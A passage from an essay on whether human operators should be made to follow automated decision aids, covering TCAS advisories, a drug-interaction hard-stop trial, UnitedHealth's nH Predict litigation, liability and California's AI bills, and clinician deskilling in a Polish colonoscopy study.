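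Obeying every advisory can be worthwhile even if most are not true warnings of a collision. Many concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway. Suppose obeying prevents a collision only once in 10,000 advisories. By the condition given earlier, obeying every advisory is still worthwhile if a collision is more than 9,999 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. A collision can kill hundreds of people, while most manoeuvres take the aircraft a few hundred feet from its altitude, which the crew can soon regain. Abrupt manoeuvres can injure people, however. Albright reports 11 serious injuries in the Japanese incident.

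### A software block on two drugs

Warfarin slows blood clotting, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens its effect, so patients who take both can bleed dangerously. Prescribing software can warn clinicians about such combinations, but they often ignore the warnings. Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tested whether a near hard stop would work better. Unlike a full hard stop, it lets a clinician proceed with the order after an extra step, typically a call to the pharmacy.

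The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to face the block or to continue with the existing arrangement, in which pharmacists intervened. Clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for either drug, 342 of which set off alerts, according to Penn Medicine. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes after 57.2% of alerts with the block, compared with 13.5% under the existing arrangement.

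The block clearly reduced reordering. Clinicians refrained from reordering in 111 of 194 alerts with the block and 20 of 148 without it. At the rate without the block, they would have refrained in about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the block seems to have prevented about 85 orders. But four patients in the group with the block were treated late, and the university's review board for human research stopped the trial in February 2007.

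That is one known delay for about every 21 orders prevented. Whether preventing the orders was worth the delays depends on how many of the 85 orders would have led to a serious bleed and how much harm the delays did. The share of orders that clinicians abandoned measures neither. Doctors can sometimes give both drugs safely by monitoring the patient's clotting and adjusting the dose of warfarin, so many of the prevented orders might have done no harm.

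The 10-minute limit also makes the result harder to interpret. A clinician who tried again an hour later would count as having complied, even if the patient then received both drugs. Even with the block, clinicians reordered within the 10 minutes in more than four in ten alerts.

Brian Strom, who led the trial, said the block worked extremely well but "actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, he recommends using hard stops "extremely judiciously" and gives the example of blocking isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for pregnant women. An absolute block is reasonable there because practically no pregnant patient should receive the drug, whereas a few patients did need warfarin and the antibiotic together.

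Requiring clinicians only to respond to an alert before continuing avoids such delays but may achieve little. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested such an alert for patients prescribed warfarin with certain painkillers. It was no better at preventing the combination than an ordinary alert that clinicians could ignore.

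Later studies of hard stops are mostly favourable. In a 2018 systematic review, Powers and colleagues found that hard stops often improved clinicians' practice and sometimes patients' health. They also found reports of delayed care, more frequent alerts and workarounds, in which clinicians avoided the blocked step. For example, a doctor who can't place an order on screen may phone it in or choose a different drug that the software does not check. The hospital's records will then show that the block succeeded, regardless of the patient's outcome.

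Hospitals often consider forcing staff to comply with alerts because too many unhelpful ones have led staff to stop paying attention, a problem known as alert fatigue. Strom told HCPLive that there are millions of possible drug interactions and that researchers have proved very few of them clinically important. Making staff obey alerts about the others would only give them more reason to find workarounds. A hospital would do better to remove the useless alerts first and then see how often staff still ignore the rest.

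### An insurer's forecast of the length of care

In the third setting, staff decided how long to pay for care. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for older and disabled Americans under the federal Medicare programme. A patient leaving hospital may need rehabilitation in a nursing facility, and the insurer can stop paying once it judges that she no longer needs it. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, developed an algorithm called nH Predict that forecasts how many days of care such a patient will need by comparing her with about six million others in a database.

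STAT (2023), a health news site, reported that naviHealth employees had complained in 2021 that superiors were rejecting their efforts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several cases involved patients who still needed daily infusions for infections. A second STAT investigation, summarised in the newsletter *Breaking News* (2023), cited internal documents that set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast length. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal for missing it.

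For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no discretion. If it applied to an average over many patients, they could extend one stay only by shortening another.

UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, disputes this account. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025) that medical directors make every coverage decision under Medicare's criteria, and that staff use the tool to suggest services and help families plan the next step in care. No court has yet decided which account is right.

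Even a very good forecast would not justify such a target. Suppose 100 similar patients need 20 days on average, and half of them need longer. If the insurer stops paying for all of them on day 20, 50 lose coverage too soon, although the forecast was right for the group. The target would also make the forecast look more accurate than it is, because many patients leave when the payments stop. If an employee can see that a patient still needs daily infusions, that should justify an exception.

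### What the lawsuit has and has not established

Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The newsletter's founder, Wendell Potter, is a critic of the insurance industry.

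The complaint alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, with nothing known about the other 9,980. The 90% figure is therefore not the algorithm's error rate, though many people have repeated it as one. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, but with so few appeals, the insurer could still have left a great many mistaken denials in place.

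The plaintiffs also accuse the insurer of approving appeals that reach a late stage so that patients never complete the appeals process, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). If this is true, some reversals were a legal tactic and are weak evidence about whether the original denials were wrong, which makes the 90% even harder to interpret.

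The strongest outside evidence comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to an account of the report submitted to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025), UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold. The timing fits the plaintiffs' claims, because the company began using nH Predict in July 2019. But the company may have changed other policies in those years, and a higher denial rate does not show which denials were wrong.

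In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal law preempted them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on the insurer's promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to win without showing that the algorithm was inaccurate, if they can show that it replaced these staff and physicians.

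The *Order* (2026) issued in March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians. The company must also hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care. Those records may reveal more about whether staff had to follow the algorithm than its source code would, and the court did not order the company to produce the code. The court expressly left for later whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

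The lawsuit is nearly three years old but still at an early stage. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the company asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came far too late. HEALTH CARE un-covered describes the recent filings as mostly routine scheduling orders and a new answer from the company, and mentions nothing that settles the central dispute.

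### Whether the aviation rule fits a hospital alert

The table compares the three settings with the one Adam Hart describes, in which a sepsis alert automatically leads to an order for fluids. The nH Predict column is based on the allegations.

| | TCAS command | Block on the two drugs | nH Predict target | Sepsis alert with a fluid order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Seconds | Varies with the patient | Days | Minutes or longer |
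| Does safety depend on someone else obeying too? | Yes, the other crew | No | No | No |
| What the duty controls | One brief manoeuvre | One pair of drugs | The length of a course of care | Treatment of patients with many different conditions |
| Exceptions | Danger to the aircraft; stall, wind shear and terrain warnings | An extra step to get past the block | Superiors rejected requests for longer stays | Depends on the hospital |
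| Who benefits from obedience | Everyone on both aircraft | Most of the patients | The insurer, when stays are shorter | The patient, if the fluids suit her |

The most important reason pilots must obey alerts does not apply to nurses. When Hart refused to give the fluids, he didn't make it dangerous for another nurse to follow the protocol with another patient. Hospital teams do sometimes need everyone to act on one plan, such as when several people are resuscitating a patient, but a team leader can provide that plan and change it when a colleague notices something.

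The manager could fairly reply that pilots would have good reason to obey TCAS even without the need to coordinate, because they have only seconds and it calculates the encounter better than they can. This argument applies quite well to a dispatcher with a cardiac arrest alert, who also has very little time and can mostly undo what she does. It applies less well to a nurse with an order for fluids, who usually has time to look quickly at the patient and can't easily undo the treatment.

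Testing also differs. Engineers run TCAS through many simulated encounters before release, and aircraft from different airlines use compatible logic. Another aircraft's distance and altitude mean the same thing over Germany as over Japan, but the Epic sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals to catch the same share of cases. TCAS also works out the manoeuvre itself, whereas a sepsis alert estimates whether the patient has sepsis and the hospital decides which treatment should follow, so testing the alert's accuracy doesn't test whether that treatment is safe.

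TCAS and hospital orders also differ in how exceptions are detected. When following a TCAS command would risk a stall or hitting terrain, other instruments detect the danger and sound their own warnings, and the pilot follows a ranking set in advance. A hospital could handle kidney failure the same way if it were already in the patient's record. But when the only sign that an order should be stopped is a catheter that a nurse happens to see, only the nurse can raise the exception. Taking away her power to stop the order would remove the hospital's only safeguard at that point.

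A pilot also shares the consequences of her decision with her passengers, and her airline gains nothing from a needless climb. An insurer saves money whenever a patient leaves early, so it has a reason unrelated to accuracy for enforcing a forecast. One way to check an employer's motives is to see whether it enforces the forecast in both directions. If nH Predict forecast 25 days and a coordinator wanted to stop paying after 20, a manager who cared only about accuracy would object as firmly as if the coordinator wanted to pay for 30.

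## Who answers for the harm when an operator follows or overrides

If Adam Hart had given the fluids and his patient's lungs had filled with fluid, her family could have blamed Hart, the charge nurse who cited the alert, the hospital that attached a protocol to it, or the company that made the software. If he had refused and she had died of sepsis, they would probably have blamed him first. Answering for a harm can mean deserving blame, paying compensation or having to explain what happened, and these may fall on different parties.

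### Responsibility and control

One simple argument for excusing operators who must follow a decision aid is that people deserve blame for a harm only if they controlled whether it happened. On this argument, these operators have no such control, so the blame belongs to whoever made them follow the aid.

That is right about a hard stop, but most compulsion works through threats, and a nurse who faces discipline can still refuse, as Hart did. How far the threat excuses her depends on what she stands to lose and how much harm she can foresee. Fear of a reprimand might excuse a needless blood test, but not an injection she was sure would kill the patient.

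Compulsion is also no excuse for an operator who would have done the same thing anyway. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act he could not have avoided, if he did it for his own reasons. If a nurse examines a patient carelessly, decides that he needs fluids and gives them, she can't excuse herself by pointing out that the hospital would have disciplined her for refusing. The excuse therefore applies only when the operator disagreed with the aid. A hospital often can't tell when that happened, because a nurse who has to follow every alert has little reason to record her own view, or even to form one.

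International law does not excuse a soldier simply because he had orders, even though armies depend on obedience more than hospitals do. Under the Nuremberg Principles, which the United Nations' International Law Commission formulated in 1950, he is responsible if "a moral choice was in fact possible to him". The Rome Statute (1998), which set up the International Criminal Court, is more lenient about war crimes. It excuses a soldier who was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, unless the order was manifestly unlawful.

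A similar test for nurses would excuse one who followed a mistaken alert unless any competent nurse would have seen the danger. This seems fair, since a nurse can't detect a flaw in the model but can see a patient's catheter. But it is fair only if she may refuse to follow the alert when the danger is obvious. Otherwise, her hospital could discipline her for refusing, and a court could blame her for obeying.

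David Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), argued that a soldier can be right to obey a mistaken order if it came from a political process that was good enough at making such decisions. By the same reasoning, a nurse may be right to follow a wrong alert if her hospital tested the alert system properly, but she rarely knows whether it did.

Pilots who obey a collision warning are better protected. American regulations let a pilot depart from a controller's clearance to follow a command from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS), and international procedures relieve the controller of responsibility for separating that aircraft from others the manoeuvre affects. The pilot does not answer for whether the command was right, but still answers for flying the manoeuvre correctly and for recognising the few situations in which another warning takes priority.

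A hospital could divide responsibility in the same way. The nurse would answer for giving the treatment competently, watching the patient and reporting any danger she noticed, while the hospital would answer for ordering that treatment for patients like this one. In the earlier example of 40 overrides, a ban prevented 24 errors and caused 16. A hospital that adopts such a ban knows it will harm some patients, though not which ones. Their injuries result from the hospital's policy, and it would be wrong to record them as nurses' mistakes.

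### The moral crumple zone

Blame often falls on the person nearest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator of an automated system takes the blame for what it did, although they had only limited control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

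One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The operators made a mistake, but the designers had given them a misleading light.

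The death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018, is a harder case. Uber's software failed to identify her correctly as she crossed the road, and the company relied on the safety driver to brake in an emergency. The driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but she could still be a "crumple zone" in Elish's sense if she bore more than her share of the blame. Judging that requires some view of Uber's share.

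Courts can hold people other than the operator responsible for an accident, as one did after the Überlingen collision. The controller had been working alone while some of his equipment was out of service for maintenance. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic company, including managers, of negligent homicide.

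An operator can end up in the crumple zone, blamed for a decision aid's failure, whether or not she may override the aid. If she has to follow it, she is still the person who carried out the harmful act, such as giving an injection. If she may override it, the developer can argue that she should have. A right to override can therefore expose her to more blame, unless the law also limits who may use that right against her.

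### How jurors judge clinicians who accept or reject AI advice

Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how lay people assign blame in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They gave 2,000 American adults one of four short scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants then judged how reasonable the physician's decision had been.

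Participants in a study by Tobia and colleagues judged physicians more favourably for giving standard care and for following the AI. When the AI advised standard care, they therefore judged a physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect the physician in the same way. The researchers conclude that liability is unlikely to discourage physicians from using such systems and may even encourage their use.

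In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682). The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about an AI system that had examined the same images. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient.

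| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 65% |
| It also found nothing | 50% | 64% |
| It also found nothing, with its error rate for such results | 34% | 56% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| It flagged the abnormality, with its error rate for such flags | 49% | 73% |

In the brain bleed case, participants were about 17 percentage points more likely to side against the radiologist when the radiologist had overridden a correct AI flag than when there was no AI. Telling participants how often the AI's flags were wrong eliminated that increase. In the cancer case, the same information made only a small difference, which may have been due to chance. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the radiologist did not fare clearly better than with no AI unless participants were told how rarely the AI missed one.

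Participants in both studies decided without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims never reach a jury. Every radiologist in Bernstein's study had missed a real abnormality, so the study doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who acted on a false alarm and put a healthy patient through a needless procedure.

Even so, the results suggest how liability can make operators defer even when no rule requires it. By the condition given earlier, the worse a miss is compared with a needless action, the less likely an alert has to be true to be worth following. Suppose a missed bleed is 50 times as bad for a patient as a needless scan. The radiologist should then follow any flag with more than about a 2% chance of being true. But she risks a lawsuit if she overrides a true flag and loses almost nothing by ordering a needless scan. If a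 miss is 500 times as bad for her personally, it is in her interest to follow flags with a chance of only 0.2%. Her patients therefore get extra scans, even though her employer does not require her to follow the flags.

### Moving responsibility towards designers and deployers

Lawyers have begun to ask whether a doctor is negligent if she does not defer to a more accurate AI system. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that under English law the system's accuracy alone does not make her negligent. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so a court can find that a whole profession's practice is out of date. Judges have already used this power to examine why doctors did not use an available diagnostic test,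 and they could in time do the same when doctors ignore a very accurate AI system. Berz quotes American scholars who expect malpractice law to require doctors to use superior machines for some kinds of diagnosis.

Berz replies that the legal test is what it is reasonable for a human decision-maker to understand and act on, which cannot be determined from statistics about the system. She would recognise a duty to use or follow a system only if two conditions were met. Before a hospital adopts the system, the people responsible must have validated and endorsed it and disclosed enough about how it performs. Once it is in use, each output must come with enough information for a doctor to interpret it for her patient.

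This moves part of the burden of justification from the clinician to those who design, approve and endorse the system. Berz also argues that courts may draw adverse inferences when evidence is missing because a party failed to keep or disclose information it controlled. For example, if a hospital had not recorded which inputs produced a disputed alert, a court could infer that the record would have hurt the hospital's case. The brain-bleed results suggest that such disclosure would also help clinicians, because jurors were more forgiving once they knew how often the flags were wrong.

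An official endorsement can also add to the pressure on staff to follow an alert. Berz notes that English doctors who follow clinical guidelines usually have strong evidence that they acted reasonably, while those who depart from them have to explain why. If courts treated an endorsed alert like a guideline, only staff who overrode it would have to defend their decision.

Berz keeps the clinician as the legally accountable decision-maker. This makes sense for a doctor who can reject the output, but is less convincing for a nurse whose hospital has already made the decision. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence, but that does not help a patient if the nurse acted reasonably and a faulty rule caused the harm. The patient then needs a direct claim against the hospital or the developer.

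There are good reasons to allow claims against the hospital and developer. They choose the alert's threshold and what happens after an alert, and they can learn from thousands of outcomes, whereas the nurse sees a handful. They can also spread the cost of compensation. The main risk is that hospitals stop using helpful systems. In *Vote NO on AB 2575*, a letter to state senators, the California Hospital Association's coalition warned that new liability would force providers to reconsider whether to keep using decision aids.

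### California's two bills

California's legislature passed one bill on clinicians' freedom to use their own judgment, AB 1979, and another on retaliation and liability, AB 2575. Governor Newsom signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pressed for that season, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026).

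From 1 January 2027, AB 1979 requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' practices to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a decision aid informs a patient's care (enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1979*, 2026). Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) likewise describes a duty to preserve that ability, but Holland & Knight summarise it as a duty to ensure that the provider exercises such judgement. If a nurse is free to override alerts but accepts every one without thinking, her hospital may well have met the enacted duty, but it would struggle to meet the one that Holland & Knight describe.

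The legislature had considered a stricter version in April. It would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, and that a professional actually exercised judgement in approving decisions based on it, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The California Hospital Association objected to an "accountability mismatch", because the duty fell on the hospital although the judgement was the clinician's. The 2 July version had the softer wording, according to an August analysis by the board. The association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as neutral on the amended bill.

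The law probably rules out a hard stop that a clinician cannot get past, but it is less clear about a protocol that she may leave only with a superior's permission. It protects her judgement only within her scope of practice, so it would not have let Hart prescribe dopamine. It applies only to licensed health care providers, not to child protection caseworkers. The section lets the state's medical boards deal with violations by physicians, and licensing boards can seek an injunction against unlicensed practice. It sets no fine for a hospital and does not mention retaliation.

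AB 2575 would have banned retaliation and, according to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), limited a defence used in lawsuits. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that a later event was a "superseding cause", one important enough to break the link between its own fault and the harm. The bill would have stopped those who develop, modify, select or deploy a decision aid from arguing that a health worker's failure to override it was such a cause. The worker could still have been at fault, but that failure would not have released the others from liability.

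California already bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because of the veto, a developer that can't blame its software may still try to blame the clinician who relied on it, which is close to a moral crumple zone in law. Hospitals gain less than developers from blaming the clinician, because they are usually liable for their own nurses' negligence anyway.

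The nurses who sponsored both bills wanted to prevent this. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* describes AB 2575 as stopping companies from scapegoating the worker who used the tool. Hospitals argued that the bill would have protected bad overrides as well as good ones. The California Hospital Association's coalition said the bill gave workers "unrestrained authority" to override without review, and exposed hospitals to liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline.

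A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, was similarly worried in April about shielding employees from professional accountability. Legislators then narrowed the ban to retaliation "based solely on" an override or on reliance, and stated that workers still had to meet the standard of care. These changes answer much of the hospitals' objection, since an employer could have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment.

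But the amendment created one of the problems Newsom cited for his veto. According to Holland & Knight, he thought the "solely" standard impractical and the labor commissioner unqualified to judge clinical care. If a hospital dismisses a nurse who overrode an alert and also completed her notes late, it can say the notes were part of the reason, so the ban might protect very few people. If it says the override was negligent, the commissioner has to decide a medical question. The legislature could send that question to the nurse's licensing board, but fixing the "solely" standard would require a different test, such as whether she would have kept her job if she had followed the alert.

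Newsom also signed SB 947, which from July 2027 prevents employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on software output. A hospital could not dismiss a nurse just because software gave her a low compliance score. It might still discipline her for a particular override if a manager had other evidence.

### The federal bill and the European AI Act

A bill pending in the U.S. Senate, the Right to Override Act (S. 2997), would protect clinicians more broadly. Senators Markey and Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. Employers would have to let clinicians override an output promptly whenever, in the clinicians' professional judgement, this was appropriate for the patient. An employer that punished such an override could face a penalty of up to $76,987, or up to ten times that for repeat violations. The bill would also cover clinicians who make coverage decisions for insurers,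 including licensed staff who use a tool such as nH Predict.

The federal bill's main ban on punishment protects only clinicians who override an output. California's AB 2575 would also have protected those who relied on one, so a nurse who followed a wrong alert would have been safer from her employer under that bill. The federal bill also does not protect clinicians from patients' lawsuits. Its limits on sharing records of clinicians' overrides do not apply in malpractice and negligence cases, so a patient's lawyer could use those records against a clinician.

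Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions don't establish who is liable when oversight fails. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but has since withdrawn it. Berz criticises the proposal's assumption that a clinician who acts on AI advice raises no special difficulty for liability.

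The duties in Article 14 were due to apply from August 2026 in areas such as hiring, justice and emergency dispatch, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A new system for detecting cardiac arrest in emergency calls would probably fall under the December 2027 date.

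### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some prohibit decisions based solely on an algorithm, while others require that a person keep discretion or contribute meaningfully to the decision. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They often fail to notice an algorithm's errors, and their overrides can make decisions worse. He argues that the policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong.

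Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, used similar evidence to argue for her bill. In a statement that the Medical Board of California reproduces, she cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model assisted them, and concludes that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea". Her law still depends on a human in the loop, but it does not require a hospital to show that its clinicians can detect a faulty output.

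Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

One reply is that imperfect oversight can still be much better than none. Workers at the Allegheny County hotline, for instance, followed the tool less often when its scores were wrong. Green's evidence also gives little support for requiring operators to defer, because people shouldn't be made to follow an algorithm that is too flawed for human oversight to correct.

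A legislature can also require both kinds of oversight. The danger is that it will pass only the cheaper one, and the hospital association's change of position on AB 1979 is consistent with that concern, though the association may simply have found the new duty more workable. But Newsom also signed SB 503, which requires developers to document how their systems perform and hospitals to monitor them for bias. The Right to Override Act would require employers to review outputs that staff frequently override, so that clinicians' objections could count as evidence against the system.

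## What reliance on the system does to operators' skill

Relying on a system may weaken the judgement that an operator needs to override it well. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Direct evidence of such skill loss is scarce. The narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?* found it in only one medical study, of Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

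Deskilling and never-skilling also need different evidence. Researchers have to compare an operator with her earlier self to show that she has lost a skill, and compare a trainee with trainees who learned without the system to show that she never gained it.

### How a skill fades or fails to form

The most obvious cause is lack of practice. Once a tool reliably does part of a task, people do that part less often and turn to other things. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A doctor whose software marks possible growths might spend less effort scanning for them and more exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues see this as harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that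 staff need when the software is absent or wrong.

Operators also learn less from their mistakes if they see the system's answer first. Suppose a dispatcher decides that a patient has fainted and later hears that his heart had stopped. She can go back over the call and work out what she missed. If an alert appears before she has decided, she can learn whether it was right, but not whether she would have recognised the arrest without it.

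Attention can change much faster than skill. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues (2022), people moved their eyes a shorter distance over colonoscopy images when AI marked possible growths, and they mistook normal tissue for growths more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, infer that doctors wait for the markings instead of searching systematically. A doctor who does this might still search well if she tried, so a poor result without AI does not prove that she has lost skill.

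A trainee has no earlier skill to fall back on. If software marks growths for her from her first day, she may never learn to search for them herself. Her supervisors may not find this out until the software fails, because they cannot tell from her results with it switched on.

### What a duty to follow would add

A nurse who may override an alert has to assess the patient to decide whether to do so. If she must follow every alert, her assessment won't change the patient's care, and on a busy shift she probably won't take the time to make one. The requirement could therefore give her less practice at assessing patients, even if she sees as many alerts as before.

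How much practice she loses depends on which duty she has. In the earlier example of a rare condition, the system issued alerts for 585 of 10,000 patients. If she must act on every alert, she no longer has a reason to judge those 585 cases herself, but she still has good reason to watch the other 9,415 for cases the system missed. If she must stand down when there is no alert, she loses that reason too, so this duty should do far more damage to both her practice and her attention.

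Requiring operators to follow a decision aid could improve or worsen the feedback they get on their own judgment. If a hospital requires a blood test after every alert, a nurse sees results even for the alerts she would have dismissed, and can learn that some of her doubts were mistaken. If she were free to skip those tests, she would never find out. But if the hospital requires treatment after every alert, she can learn very little from a patient's recovery about whether the alert was correct.

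Requiring operators to follow the system probably harms trainees most. An experienced nurse may go on judging patients out of habit, but a new nurse hasn't formed that habit. She also has fewer chances to hear senior colleagues argue about whether an alert is right, because the answer no longer affects what anyone does.

If these predictions are right, a mandate's own effects could make it look justified. Operators who had stopped judging cases for themselves would make poor overrides if allowed to, and the hospital could cite these as a reason to keep the mandate. These predictions are inferred from the mechanisms, though, and research on skill has so far mostly compared people who had an aid with people who did not.

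### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a standard measure of quality because doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during examinations. As part of a randomised trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after,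 leaving out the first 100 at each centre. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the software arrived (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). That would reduce a starting rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%.

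The fall did not appear in advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer. Doctors found 0.062 of them per examination before and 0.063 after, and they found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change.

On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), about three percentage points less than before the software arrived. Anyone who compared only the days with and without AI would have credited the software with a gain of about three points. Yuichi Mori, the senior author, suggested in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that earlier randomised trials might have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, finds this suggestion hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison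 group had used AI.

Budzyń and colleagues think the most likely cause is over-reliance, which leaves doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. They cite Troya's eye-tracking study and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected support from AI. Both studies concern attention, so the over-reliance explanation could be true even if the doctors had not lost the ability to recognise an adenoma.

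### Objections to the study, and the replies

Because the study compares two periods, other changes between them could explain the result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors who were tired or hurried from the extra work might have found fewer adenomas even if AI had not been introduced.

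The paper attributes the increase to Poland's suspension of its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The figures cover only diagnostic examinations, so the extra ones may have replaced screening examinations without adding to the doctors' total workload. But taking more patients from the waiting lists also strengthens the objection that the patients were different, since people who had been waiting may have had less urgent symptoms or fewer adenomas.

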